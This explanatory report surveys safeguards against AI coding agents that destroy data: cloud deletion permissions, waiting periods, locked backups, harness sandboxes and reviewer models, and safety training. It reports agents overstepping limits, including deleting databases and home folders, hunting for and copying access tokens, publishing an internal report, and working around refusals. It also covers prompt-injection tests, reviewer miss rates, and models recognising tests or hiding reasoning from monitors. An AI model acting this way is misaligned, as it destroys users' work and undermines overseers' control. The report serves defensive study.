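Large cloud providers already offer permissions this narrow for encryption keys, because destroying a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires a specific permission to delete a key, according to its *Schedule key deletion*. In Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing keys, passwords and certificates, a deleted key can't be used but can still be recovered. Permanently destroying it requires a second operation, called a purge, which has its own permission. Microsoft suggests giving that permission to a different, trusted role, so that one account can't cause an immediate loss.

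The separation disappears if the agent runs with the credentials of the account's owner, who can do both. Narrow scopes also don't help when an agent has to delete old disks and picks the wrong one.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period does protect against that mistake, since the customer can cancel the deletion until the period ends. AWS requires a wait of 7 to 30 days before it deletes an encryption key, and uses 30 unless the customer chooses otherwise. Google Cloud's *Key version states* also gives 30 days as the default, with a range of 24 hours to 120 days for most keys. Microsoft keeps deleted key vaults and their contents for 90 days by default, though customers can shorten this to 7. Railway now allows only 48 hours for deleted volumes, so someone who deletes a volume on Friday evening has until Sunday evening to notice.

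People notice a pending deletion because the item stops working. A program that still needs an encryption key, for example, starts to fail while somebody can still restore the key, so the customer suffers an outage instead of a permanent loss. AWS customers can also set an alarm that goes off when anything tries to use a key awaiting deletion.

Sometimes nothing fails before the wait ends. No program had read archive-2 for months, so its deletion might go unnoticed until then. AWS describes a worse case involving asymmetric keys, which come in pairs: a public key that encrypts data and a private key that is the only way to decrypt it. People can download the public key and keep using it after AWS has destroyed the private one. They get no error message, and nobody can ever read what they encrypt.

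A waiting period also gives less protection if users or agents can shorten it. At AWS, whoever schedules the deletion chooses the length, so an agent could choose seven days, although an administrator can enforce a longer minimum. Google fixes the length when the customer creates the key, and Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* adds that an organisation can set a minimum for its keys. Roboflow, which makes software for training image-recognition models, keeps deleted projects in the trash for 30 days but lets users empty the trash right away, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. An agent asked to free up space might do that. The strictest of these safeguards is an optional Azure setting called purge protection. Once a customer turns it on, nobody, including Microsoft, can end the wait early.

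Soft delete covers only what the service itself deletes. Railway can keep a deleted volume, but when a program connects to the database on that volume and drops its tables, the volume isn't deleted, so soft delete doesn't preserve the tables. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, the customer azarapersi reported losing every table of a live business's database this way and asked for any copy of the disk. Railway's support bot answered that the company doesn't manage the databases inside its volumes and couldn't restore the data.

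Even a successful recovery can be incomplete. For example, restoring a deleted Azure vault doesn't restore the rules about who may use it.

Callers also need to know that the wait exists. Meirelon kept deleting the same Railway volume. Railway had emailed a restore link, but the API's success message didn't mention the wait and the dashboard didn't show the volume. Meirelon pointed out that a message such as "queued for deletion — retained for 48h" would have ended the confusion at the first attempt instead of the fifth. A clear reply matters more for an agent, which may have no access to the email and would have to rely on the API's reply alone.

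A waiting period before deletion annoys customers who meant to delete something. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous Railway customer couldn't reinstall a program because the deleted volume still counted towards a resource limit, and asked for a way to force the deletion. Azure customers similarly can't reuse the name of a deleted vault until the waiting period ends. Providers will be tempted to add a "delete now" option, but an agent could also use it if it works with the ordinary token.

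### Settings and flags that the caller can change

AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says that deletion protection is on by default for databases that customers create in AWS's web console. A single request to modify the database can switch it off without interrupting service.

The setting stops a script whose list of databases includes the wrong one. It does much less against an agent that reads the refusal and figures out which setting to change. To prevent this, the customer can withhold permission to modify databases, but an agent that manages them probably needs that permission for ordinary work.

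Flags, which are extra words in a command that change what it does, are weaker still. AWS asks anyone deleting a database to choose between saving a final snapshot and skipping it. This is good design, because nobody loses the snapshot by forgetting about it, but an agent can write "skip-final-snapshot" as easily as a person can. AWS also makes people type "delete me" before deleting a database on its website, but not on the command line. AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* describes the same difference for backups. So AWS requires typed confirmation only where a person is likely to be present.

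One way to test these measures is to imagine that the agent sends every request its token permits. The key is still protected if the agent lacks permission to purge it or faces a waiting period it can't shorten. Deletion protection fails if the same token can switch it off, and a flag fails because the agent can set it. A person's approval works only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use, such as a prompt on that person's phone.

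### Backups out of the agent's reach

PocketOS's backups disappeared from view along with its volume, and AWS has a similar default for databases. AWS warns that *DeleteDBInstance* deletes a database's automated backups too and that customers can't recover them, though the caller can ask to keep them. Manual snapshots survive, but an agent whose token can also delete snapshots could remove them with further requests. AWS tells customers who delete a database by accident to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days, but that is too uncertain to rely on.

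Locked backups are much stronger. AWS lets customers lock a backup vault so that, after a grace period, no one can delete its backups before they expire, not even the root user, who has full power over the account. AWS offers a similar lock for individual stored files. If PocketOS had kept daily copies under such a lock, the token used to delete its database couldn't have deleted them, however broad its permissions were.

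The copies would still have been up to a day old, so PocketOS would have lost the bookings made since the last copy. A customer who locks the wrong data for seven years by mistake also has to pay to store it for that long.

### Caps on volume and value

A service can cap a caller's activity by counting what the caller has done and refusing requests that would exceed a limit. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes such limits in software from Prisma, whose tool the agent used when it dropped 87 tables. In Madden's example, the software stops database queries at ten thousand rows or one second. It also rejects any delete command that doesn't specify which rows to delete, since that command would empty the table.

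A cap has to limit the right quantity. PocketOS lost its database in one request, so a limit of ten deletions an hour would not have stopped it. A limit of $500 per payment still allows an agent stuck in a loop to send a hundred payments and spend $50,000, unless there is also a daily total. A cap also doesn't stop unauthorised actions that stay below the limit, such as the document-signing contract in OpenAI's example, which was within the approved amount.

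Unlike most checks, caps limit the loss without anyone having to work out what the agent was trying to do. As long as the agent can't raise the cap itself, the customer knows the worst case in advance.

### Prisma's case that these are "tool failures"

Madden uses Prisma's history to argue that agent disasters with databases are "tool failures" and "aren't really agent failures." Designers of database tools have long assumed that users know what they are doing and are to blame if they lose data. Agents make the same mistakes with these tools as people do, but faster.

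Older versions of Prisma had some serious hazards. A reset command wiped the whole database. It was meant for starting over during development, but Prisma recommended it whenever a database got into a state the software couldn't manage. Its error messages included flags, such as "--accept-data-loss", that overrode its warnings. In the 87-table case, the tool also didn't check whether the project's settings pointed to the production database, which they did. Prisma stopped offering resets in version 6.5, and in August 2025 it added a confirmation step for when it detects a coding agent (Prisma, 2025).

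A loss in late July 2026 supports Madden's argument better, because the agent had no warning to ignore. Older versions of Prisma plan a change to a database's structure by replaying all earlier changes in a second, disposable "shadow" database. Prisma normally creates this database itself, but if the hosting company doesn't allow that, the developer has to supply the address of one. Prisma then wipes whatever is at that address without asking.

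According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer gave a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 access to a personal project's production database, hosted by Supabase. While repairing the database's structure, the agent ran Prisma's "migrate diff" command, which compares two versions of a structure, and entered the production database's address as that of the shadow database. Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

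Few people would expect a command called "diff" to erase anything. Azarapersi lost the tables on Railway through the same command and the same wrong address, and describes running it personally. When people and agents make the same mistake with a tool, the tool is at least partly at fault. It isn't solely at fault here, because Prisma's documentation warned against using one address for both databases, and the Supabase developer had given the agent access to production.

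Prisma 8 removes both traps. It has no reset command, so an agent has no prompt to accept and no flag to force a reset. It also has no shadow database, because it plans changes by comparing two recorded versions of the structure without connecting to any database. Each database stores a marker of its current version, and each planned change records the version it starts from. If the two don't match, Prisma does not run the change.

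This check can miss a change aimed at the wrong database, although Madden says it stops such changes. Staging and production are often on the same version just before a change, and a change meant for staging would then pass the check in production.

### Consent to one exact change

After the PocketOS deletion, a programmer described APIs that issue a one-time code for a specific change, so that approval for one deletion can't be used for another.

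Prisma 8 comes close to this with a command that updates a database to match the structure in the developer's code. Prisma's *db update* explains that a dry run lists each table or field whose data the update would lose. Suppose a developer renames the field "name" to "fullName" in the code. The tool finds that one field has gone and another has appeared. If it just made the database match, it would delete everyone's name and add an empty field. Instead, it prompts the developer to choose between a rename, which keeps the data, and a deletion, which doesn't.

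In an automated run, the tool does not continue until the caller has answered each question by name. Permission to delete a table called "Legacy" doesn't extend to any other table. The run fails if the caller gives a permission that the update doesn't need, so a script can't carry a standing list of permissions. Prisma seems to have tightened this recently, since in July Madden described a single flag that accepted every deletion in the current plan.

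An agent can still meet the tool's requirements by itself. The refusal lists the flags to add, much as Prisma's old error messages did, and the agent can copy them into its next attempt. Madden answers that the old flag accepted any loss, while the new ones accept only the losses they name. This helps an agent that has misunderstood the change, because it has to write the name of the table it is about to delete. It won't stop an agent that has decided to delete the table, which would require sending the one-time code to someone other than the agent.

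Some services can't list what a deletion will affect. AWS Key Management Service neither stores the data that customers encrypt with a key nor records how much there is, so it can't identify what will become unreadable if the key is deleted. AWS advises customers who are unsure to disable the key instead, which is easy to reverse. Services that can't predict the damage have even more reason to require a waiting period before deletion.

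### Getting around Prisma

Prisma is describing its own product, and Madden gives no figures on whether agents lose less data with version 8. Prisma's *Overview* still calls that version a release candidate and says the company fully supports version 7, so many projects will keep the older commands for some time.

Madden also admits that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. Most of Prisma's safeguards are on the client side, in a tool that runs on the developer's computer, while the database accepts commands from anyone with the right password. An agent that finds no reset command can still write its own instruction to drop a table.

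In July, Madden announced an upcoming remedy that would move the check to a server. For databases that Prisma hosts, an agent would ask Prisma to make the change and would never hold the database's credentials. Prisma could take a backup first. But the agent's token would still need limits, since the agent could ask the server for a destructive change.

Prisma offered less help with recovering lost data. According to its documentation, its hosted databases had no point-in-time recovery, which restores a database to its state at a chosen moment, though Prisma planned to add it in November 2026. Recovery helps even with mistakes that designers did not foresee and so did not prevent by removing dangerous commands.

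### Emails, intentions and the duty to erase

No service can recall a delivered email, and tianpan.co's *The Write Side of the Agent* puts the window for recalling a bulk email at seconds to minutes. A provider can hold messages longer before sending them, but customers who need a login code or an urgent reply won't accept an hour's wait, let alone 30 days. The longest waits are practical only for actions that few people need to take effect at once.

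A service also cannot detect that a valid request was unintended. Recovery periods work anyway, but they require the service to keep data that the customer has asked it to delete. This takes up storage and can conflict with the law.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people, in many cases, require a company to erase their personal data "without undue delay." The company normally has a month to tell them what it has done. Companies sometimes erase encrypted data by destroying its key. With Google Cloud's default settings, the customer can restore the key for 30 days, and Google then needs up to 45 more days to remove it from all its systems and backups. Google recommends keeping the 30-day default unless the customer has "specific application or regulatory requirements", but the customer must set the period when creating the key, possibly years before anyone asks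 for erasure.

The safeguards that hold best against an agent cause the most trouble when the law requires a company to erase data. A company that has locked its backups or turned on purge protection can't speed up the erasure. With Azure's ordinary soft delete, an agent without the purge permission can't permanently delete anything before the waiting period ends, but a person with the permission can erase a record the same day. That person could also misuse the permission or make a mistake with it, but for a company that stores personal data, this is probably still better than a lock that nobody can override.

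## Safeguards in the agent harness

A service can't tell whether the customer meant to delete something. The harness has better evidence, because it holds the whole conversation and every tool call from the session, including calls to other services.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two incidents inside the company. In one, somebody asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The cloud provider would probably have seen an ordinary request from an authorised account. In the other, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The site's operator couldn't have known that the report was internal. The harness, Claude Code, had a record of both the failed upload and the attempt to publish,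 and it blocked the attempt to publish.

At PocketOS, too, the agent gave a warning sign before it sent anything to Railway, by searching through files for a token. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists this behaviour among those Claude Code should block, but PocketOS was using Cursor.

A harness usually has less information than the service about what an action will destroy, though it can sometimes look this up. Claude Code now checks the state of the project before the agent runs a git command that could discard unsaved work. A harness could have queried Railway about the volume in a similar way, but its maker would have to write such a check for each service.

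### Limiting files and network access

A sandbox limits which files and network connections an agent's commands can use. The operating system enforces the limits, so they don't depend on the harness interpreting the command correctly. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, runs by default without network access and typically can't touch anything outside the current project.

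Most work fits inside these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox.

Codex's default sandbox has been stricter about changing files than about reading them. In November 2025, thomas34298 complained in *Codex can read sensitive files outside the CWD without approval* that the sandbox didn't restrict reading outside the project folder at all, which left stored keys exposed. An agent without network access can't do much with a key, but many tasks need the network. A sandbox that lets an agent connect to a cloud service usually can't distinguish a status check from a request to delete a volume. Yang (2026) points out in *AgentTrust* that an agent can also steal a customer database without leaving its sandbox, by sending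 it out over a permitted connection.

### Approving by habit

A harness can also stop and ask the user, which is in principle the best way to settle what the user meant. In practice, Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users do push back on other requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

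An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Each tester worked on code in a test environment, and partway through the session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. But even if ordinary users refused twice as often, they would approve most of the dangerous commands.

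Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any code in a given programming language, such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found the same broad Python rule among a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI.

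### Rules for known commands

A harness can compare each action with a list of dangerous ones instead of asking a person. Yang's software, AgentTrust, sits between the agent and its tools and applies 170 rules to decide whether to allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it for review. On 300 test cases, its decision matched the expected one 95% of the time, typically within a few milliseconds. It scored 96.7% on another 630 cases, but Yang had revised the rules by then and doesn't present that result as a test on unseen cases. Yang built both sets of cases. The accuracy figures include harmless commands that were correctly allowed, so they don't show what share of the dangerous ones got through.

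Rules work well for commands that are dangerous in almost any context, such as erasing a whole disk, but they can't determine whether a customer wanted a particular volume deleted. A rule can also use information from the service. For example, OpenAI's Codex asks for approval whenever a tool's own label marks it as destructive.

### A second model as reviewer

OpenAI and Anthropic now let a second model make most of the approval decisions they used to leave to the user. Trębacz and colleagues argue for keeping this reviewer separate from the agent, because an agent trying to finish a task may treat the need for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

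In Codex, a feature called Auto-review examines requests to act outside the sandbox. It considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect. In the sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

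Because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, Trębacz and colleagues measured the safety of auto-review on artificial cases. It refused 90.3% of the actions in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by doing something irreversible. The researchers warn that auto-review does not guarantee security.

Claude Code's corresponding feature is auto mode. Its reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast check flags anything suspicious for a slower check to reconsider. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, the system blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

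However, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. That is only about nine actions, so the rate is imprecise. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the change's history. The harness's main advantage over the service is access to the user's request, but the reviewer can still misread that request.

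Later results look better. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because another model graded the harm and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so they may have chosen different modes for different work.

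Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test in which auto mode did far worse, missing 81% of the actions it should have stopped across 128 ambiguous scenarios about managing servers. The choice of cases probably explains most of the difference. The paid testers saw plainly dangerous commands, whereas an ambiguous request forces the reviewer to guess what the user has authorised.

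Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with and without a reviewer. It hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, using 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access with no reviewer, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review as the reviewer. Almost none succeeded against the newest Claude models even without a reviewer, though the attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model. The test doesn't show how many mistakes a reviewer would stop when no one is attacking the agent.

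A harness can combine several of these measures. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one that filters incoming text, checks proposed actions with rules and a judge model, restricts the tools, and saves checkpoints it can return to. In tests with three harness designs and five kinds of attack, it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38% and successful attacks by about 42% on average, compared with no protection. The checkpoints could also help after an ordinary mistake, but only with things the harness can restore.

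### Keeping credentials away from the model

A harness can act as a gateway by holding the customer's token itself and adding it to a request only after its checks pass. Lin and colleagues go further and give the agent tool-specific permissions that expire after a set time or number of uses.

As with a gateway, this fails if the agent can find another token. At PocketOS, the harness would also have had to block the agent's access to either the network or the file containing the token. Agents can expose credentials without meaning any harm. Anthropic's internal incident log describes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a shared computing cluster.

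### The GPT-5.6 file deletions

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the investor Matt Shumer reported that the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted almost all the files on a Mac. Days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported losing an entire production database, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes Lemos as saying this had never happened with any other model.

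*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Shumer's agent was doing a cleanup task, while Lemos's agent had decided, without being asked, to run "destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and some wipe a database to start from a known state. A third developer, Joey Kudish, also reported that the model had deleted files it shouldn't have touched. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, OpenAI had disclosed before the release that GPT-5.6 was somewhat more likely to alter unrelated files, but described serious failures as uncommon.

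In a July 16 statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, described what OpenAI had learned from "a handful of reports". The deletions happened most often when Codex ran in full-access mode without the sandbox or Auto-review. The model had also confused two folders.

The confusion involved HOME, an environment variable (a named value that programs can look up). HOME gives the location of the user's personal folder, where most people keep nearly all their files. A programmer can temporarily point HOME at an empty folder, let a program leave its files there, and then delete that folder. If the change doesn't take effect, or no longer applies when the cleanup runs, a command to delete HOME erases the user's real folder. Sottiaux wrote that the model tried to override HOME to define a temporary folder and then deleted HOME by mistake.

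Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* links this error to the loss of nearly everything on a Mac. According to Vaughan, Lemos's loss of a database involved a different mistake.

Vaughan says every reported deletion happened in full-access mode and none behind the sandbox or approval prompts. OpenAI says only that the deletions "most commonly" happened in that mode, and a few social media posts can't establish a rate. Still, a sandbox that limits changes to the project folder would normally have stopped the agent from deleting the home folder. The first version of Codex ran in OpenAI's own containers, and the *Codex system card* had already named accidental data destruction as a possible harm if the agent ran on a user's computer instead.

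People chose full access for ordinary reasons. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who lost about 240 GB explains that the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts, so giving it more freedom seemed easier.

In the July statement, Sottiaux said that this was "not how we want the system to behave", even in full-access mode. He promised new standing instructions for the model, more guidance towards safer modes and extra safeguards in the harness.

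OpenAI then fixed both the harness and the model in August. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, which summarises Sottiaux's account, OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME and strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions. It also added reinforcement learning, training that rewards desired behaviour, to make destructive actions less likely.

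Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relying on the news site The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before running it, and that OpenAI closed off a way for full-access mode to turn on unintentionally. If that is right, some users may have run Codex without protection by accident, which makes it harder to blame them for using that mode.

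Anthropic's models made similar mistakes that August. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the model deleted a developer's home folder after misidentifying it as a temporary backup. Another developer lost a 700 GB home folder while testing safeguards against deletion, according to *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also in Tom's Hardware.

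Checking the target of each deletion should catch many errors of this kind, but agents can do damage in other ways. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger, a user of the later GPT-6 Sol in Codex, reports losses of more than $10,000. Systemd is the software that starts and manages other programs on many Linux computers. If this single account is accurate, a check designed to protect home folders might not have recognised the danger.

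### Protecting users on every service

Shumer's files were on a personal computer, so no cloud company could have offered a 48-hour recovery period. This is a strong argument for safeguards in the harness. These safeguards also cover services that have no soft delete and offer only broad tokens. OpenAI could respond to the HOME mistake by changing Codex for all its users within weeks, without needing hosting companies to change anything.

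Critics can answer that a safeguard is worth little if users turn it off. Agent builders have responded by making safeguards less annoying, which also suits them commercially. From August 14, Claude Code made auto mode, which ignores the broad rules people had written to avoid approval prompts, the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. For companies, OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes settings that administrators enforce and employees can't override.

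Someone working alone can still remove the protection. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* advises people to keep approvals and sandboxing tight and to loosen them only for trusted projects or specific workflows, but the Windows user loosened them because the sandbox got in the way. A builder can reduce the damage by keeping a few checks active in every mode. One such check, verifying what a deletion will erase, would rarely interfere with legitimate work.

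Approval by habit is harder to fix. The paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. This casts doubt on builders' hope that people will read prompts more carefully if they see far fewer of them, as they do with Auto-review. Users were more willing to reject plans, which suggests that the content of the question matters too. A prompt naming the production database about to be deleted might get more attention than a line of code, though the experiment didn't test this.

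Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. This is sensible for people who read each command carefully, but those who approve commands out of habit add very little protection. In the experiment, testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through.

The remaining objection is that other harnesses may have none of these safeguards. OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review, and Yang the code for AgentTrust, so other builders don't have to start from scratch. A service still can't rely on every harness having these safeguards, but that doesn't excuse a builder whose own agent deletes a customer's files.

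## Safeguards in model training

The safeguards in Codex and Claude Code don't protect people who run the same model in another company's harness. A model developer can extend protection to them by training the model not to take destructive actions. OpenAI describes its attempts to do this in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

### Teaching a model to leave other people's edits alone

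OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to destroy data when they found changes the user had made during the session. Suppose an agent is rewriting an online shop's payment code, and the shop's owner fixes a typo in the same file. When the agent finds a change it didn't make, it can work around it or ask about it, but it can also run a git command that resets the file and discards the fix.

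OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains how the company trained the agent not to revert a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it left those edits in place.

Cleaning up after a long session is harder, because an agent may have to undo its own changes without touching the user's, so it has to keep track of who changed what. OpenAI later trained its agents for this as well, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

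OpenAI trains its models to get the user's approval for payments and messages by following a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions about when an agent needs that approval. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 in tests on financial transactions and 0.99 on high-stakes messages. Agent builders can customise the policy when they use the model through OpenAI's API, so this protection depends partly on the harness.

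### The destructive-actions scores

OpenAI uses its destructive actions evaluation to check how well the training on conflicting edits worked. The test puts a user's changes and data in the way of a coding task and measures how well the model preserves them, with higher scores being better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) lists the 2025 scores together. Those scores are now mostly of historical interest, and the GPT-5.6 scores are the most recent included here.

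| Model | Date of system card | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | December 2025 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | December 2025 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | December 2025 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | April 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | April 2026 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5, newer figure | July 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 |
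| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 |

Training doesn't explain all of the rise up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how, with that model, OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line tool for the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. In July, OpenAI wrote that it had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts of this kind, but had trained GPT-5.6 to work without them.

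This makes the fall from 0.88 to 0.83 hard to interpret. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, approved of moving the protection into the model but called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards." The lower score may still be more useful to a company that builds its own harness, because it measures the model alone, whereas the earlier scores partly reflect prompts that another harness might not include.

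A model could also avoid overwriting anything by doing no work, so the July card adds a stricter measure that gives credit only if the model avoids overwriting anything and completes the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44, so they usually failed at least one of these requirements on these deliberately difficult tasks. Luna, the cheapest model in the family, scored 0.32.

### Severity level 3

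OpenAI also looks for ways an agent can go too far other than reverting someone's edits. It takes past coding sessions of its own employees, removes the last turn and has a new model continue from there. Another model simulates the replies of outside tools, so the test puts no real data at risk. A monitor model then grades the agent's actions from 0 to 4.

OpenAI's severity level 3 covers misaligned behaviour that would probably surprise a reasonable user, who would also "strongly object" to it. An agent reaches this level if, for example, it erases files in the cloud without asking, switches off monitoring, or uploads sensitive data to unapproved services. Level 4 covers actions in a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not observed GPT-5.6 Sol taking any.

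In April, OpenAI reported a level 3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. In July, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. The July card gives the rates in a chart, from which thezvi estimated a rate of about 0.25%, or one task in 400, for circumventing restrictions alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives more exact figures for two models on the same 54,218 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above, a rate of 0.135%, and GPT-6 Astra received 34, a rate of 0.063%. OpenAI changed its severity levels and categories between cards, so comparisons within one card are more reliable, and these figures don't show that Sol was 13 times worse than GPT-5.5.

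Two cases from OpenAI's internal use of Sol show what a level 3 flag can involve. In one, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers on shared hardware). Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be lost. In the other, a job couldn't read its files in the cloud, and Sol searched hidden folders for stored access tokens and copied them to another machine. The agent at PocketOS had also searched for a token when its own access failed.

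OpenAI suspects that the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence, especially at the highest reasoning settings. Developers want persistence because it helps agents finish long tasks, but a persistent agent is also more likely to look for a way around an obstacle that should have stopped it. The effect can be stronger when the harness supplies standing instructions, called a system prompt, that tell the model to keep going, so an agent builder can unintentionally undo some of the developer's training.

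Anthropic has looked for causes inside the model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third party's notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes an analysis of internal activity patterns associated with different emotions. Patterns associated with calm led the model to deliberate less and made destructive behaviour more likely, while patterns associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. If that holds for other models, training an agent to have a relaxed, agreeable manner could make it less careful. The notes also report that patterns associated with concealment were sometimes active when the model's written reasoning left its awareness unclear. OpenAI's monitor relies on written reasoning to identify misaligned behaviour, so it could miss such cases.

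### Does the training carry over?

Developers can't train a model on every irreversible mistake, so training has to work in situations the model hasn't seen. In OpenAI's evaluations, a gain on one test didn't carry over to a closely related one. Between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, the main destructive-actions score rose from 0.76 to 0.88. But on a harder test, in which the agent had to undo its own changes after a long session, the score for preserving the user's work fell from 0.18 to 0.08. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained for this kind of cleanup, scored 0.57 on the harder test.

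The July 2026 file deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol support the same conclusion. The model confused a temporary folder with the user's home folder, a mistake that has little to do with respecting someone's edits.

Anthropic's research suggests that the kind of training affects how well a model behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving well also helped when used in training. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

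That last result is a reason to doubt that the destructive-actions scores measure general caution, since OpenAI's training with simulated edits closely resembles its test. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

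GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence for optimism about safeguards in model training. OpenAI trained it on a large and varied set of examples of how its principles apply, then tested it on some situations devised only after training. In one, Auto-review had just refused an action. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the agent met a barrier such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

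OpenAI also tested both models in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files that made mistakes easy. Without a confirmation policy, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of the relevant tests and Astra in none. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. With the policy, which users get by default, neither model took a destructive action, but Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of tests. In these tests, training did more to prevent destructive actions than unauthorised transactions.

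These results have a weakness, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In the comparison on coding sessions, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags when cases where either model mentioned a test were excluded. This is reassuring, but excluding those cases can't rule out awareness that never appears in the written reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of its runs at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

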